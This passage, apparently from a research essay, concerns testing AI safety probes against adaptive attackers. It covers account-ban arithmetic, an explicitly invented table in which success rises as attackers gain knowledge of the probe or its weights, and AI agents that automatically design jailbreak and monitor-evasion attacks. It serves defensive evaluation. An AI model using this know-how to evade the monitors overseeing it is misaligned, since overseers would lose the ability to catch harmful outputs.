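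The other side argues that a test should resemble the threat. The 2019 guide itself says that a defence built for security should assume a realistic adversary, and a spam filter needs a different test than a self-driving car's vision system. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that simplified tests can leave out the filters, account monitoring and other obstacles that a real attacker faces. Also, if every probe fails against an attacker with full knowledge, the test can't help a company choose between them.

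Account bans show how much these obstacles can matter. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of getting harmful help unnoticed and a 90% chance of raising a flag, and the provider closes an account after three flags. The chance of success before the account closes is

1 − (90/91)³ ≈ 3.3%

so the attacker needs about 31 accounts on average. That is a minor nuisance if accounts are free, but a serious obstacle if each one requires a verified identity. Bans also make false alarms more costly. If the monitor wrongly flags 1 session in 1,000 at random, about 8% of honest users with 1,000 sessions will collect three flags.

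Full knowledge is also less of an advantage with text than with images. Nasr and colleagues found that attacks using a model's parameters were unreliable, and they generally recommend methods that work on the text directly. The more than 500 participants in their red-teaming contest beat the defences in every scenario tested. So an attack with full access isn't necessarily the worst case.

The 2019 guide states that a defence that is robust against an attacker with full knowledge is also robust against one with less. Mahmood and colleagues reply that this does not always hold in machine learning. The guide's claim is true of a defence that withstands every fully informed attacker, while the reply concerns experiments, which can only show that particular attacks failed. The guide recommends testing against both kinds of attacker, and treats a better result for the less informed one as a sign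 that the fully informed attack is faulty.

I expect most providers to need both tests, because a realistic test estimates only what attackers can do now, while a test that gives the attacker full knowledge estimates how much protection would remain if the secrets got out.

### Reporting both in one table

The table shows what such a report could look like, using invented figures for an imaginary probe. The developer tested one fixed version of the system on 200 harmful tasks, with a threshold that flagged 0.1% of ordinary sessions and 2% of harmless sessions about security. A task counts as a success if the attacker got useful harmful help without a flag. People checked a sample of the judge's decisions for errors in both directions.

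| Attacker | Effort per task | Success with probe off | Success with probe on | 95% interval with probe on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replays recorded successes | 1 query | 100% | 2% | 1–5% |
| Sees only answers and refusals | 30 queries | 50% | 7% | 4–11% |
| Sees only answers and refusals | 300 queries | 85% | 18% | 13–24% |
| Also knows the design and practises on a home-made copy | 300 queries | 85% | 35% | 29–42% |
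| Has the probe's weights and scores | 300 queries | 85% | 75% | 69–80% |
| Has the probe's weights and scores | 600 queries | 87% | 76% | 70–81% |

A company that published only the first row could say that its probe stops 98% of successful attacks. The third row better shows what a persistent user could do. Success more than doubled between 30 and 300 queries, so more queries would probably help further. The probe is still useful against this attacker, because it lowers success from 85% to 18%, but most of that benefit depends on keeping the weights secret. If they leaked, the probe would stop few attacks, and the developer would need to replace it and check whether the same attacks worked on the new one. Doubling the effort in the last row hardly changed the result, which suggests that further effort would add little to this particular attack's success.

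### Whether adaptive attacks can be automated

Many of these tests would take too much work if experts had to design each attack by hand. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences they studied. Someone had to read each paper, work out why the defence might fail, and design an objective to match.

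Early results with AI agents mostly supported them. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues gave agents the paper and code for a defence and asked them to write a program that broke it. One agent broke 75% of the defences that teachers had rewritten as clean exercises, but only 13% of those in researchers' original code. The best agent on the original code broke 21%. Giving the agents a published attack on the same defence did not help much. However, those results date from March 2025, and agents have improved a lot since then.

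A year later, *Claudini* (2026) described agents that invented new attack algorithms and tested them on language models. Against one open safety model, these algorithms succeeded on up to 80% of held-out harmful questions, compared with at most 50% for more than 30 existing methods. Algorithms the agents had developed on unrelated models also worked against a model trained to resist prompt injection. The paper proposes such automated research as the minimum standard for testing a defence. 智东西 reported that by November 2026, Anthropic's automated red-teamer was also outperforming human testers in nearly every comparison.

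The 2020 claim is therefore still right that a good attack has to fit the defence, but it is out of date about who has to do the fitting, because an agent can now do much of it. Agents also make the choice of objective more important. An agent given a misleading score can spend thousands of attempts improving the wrong thing, and its failure will make the probe look strong.

Automation weakens the objection that repeating an adaptive test after each change is impractical for developers. It also widens the range of realistic attackers, because a person with little expertise may be able to run an agent that reads about a defence and designs attacks on it. Query limits and account checks would still slow that person down.
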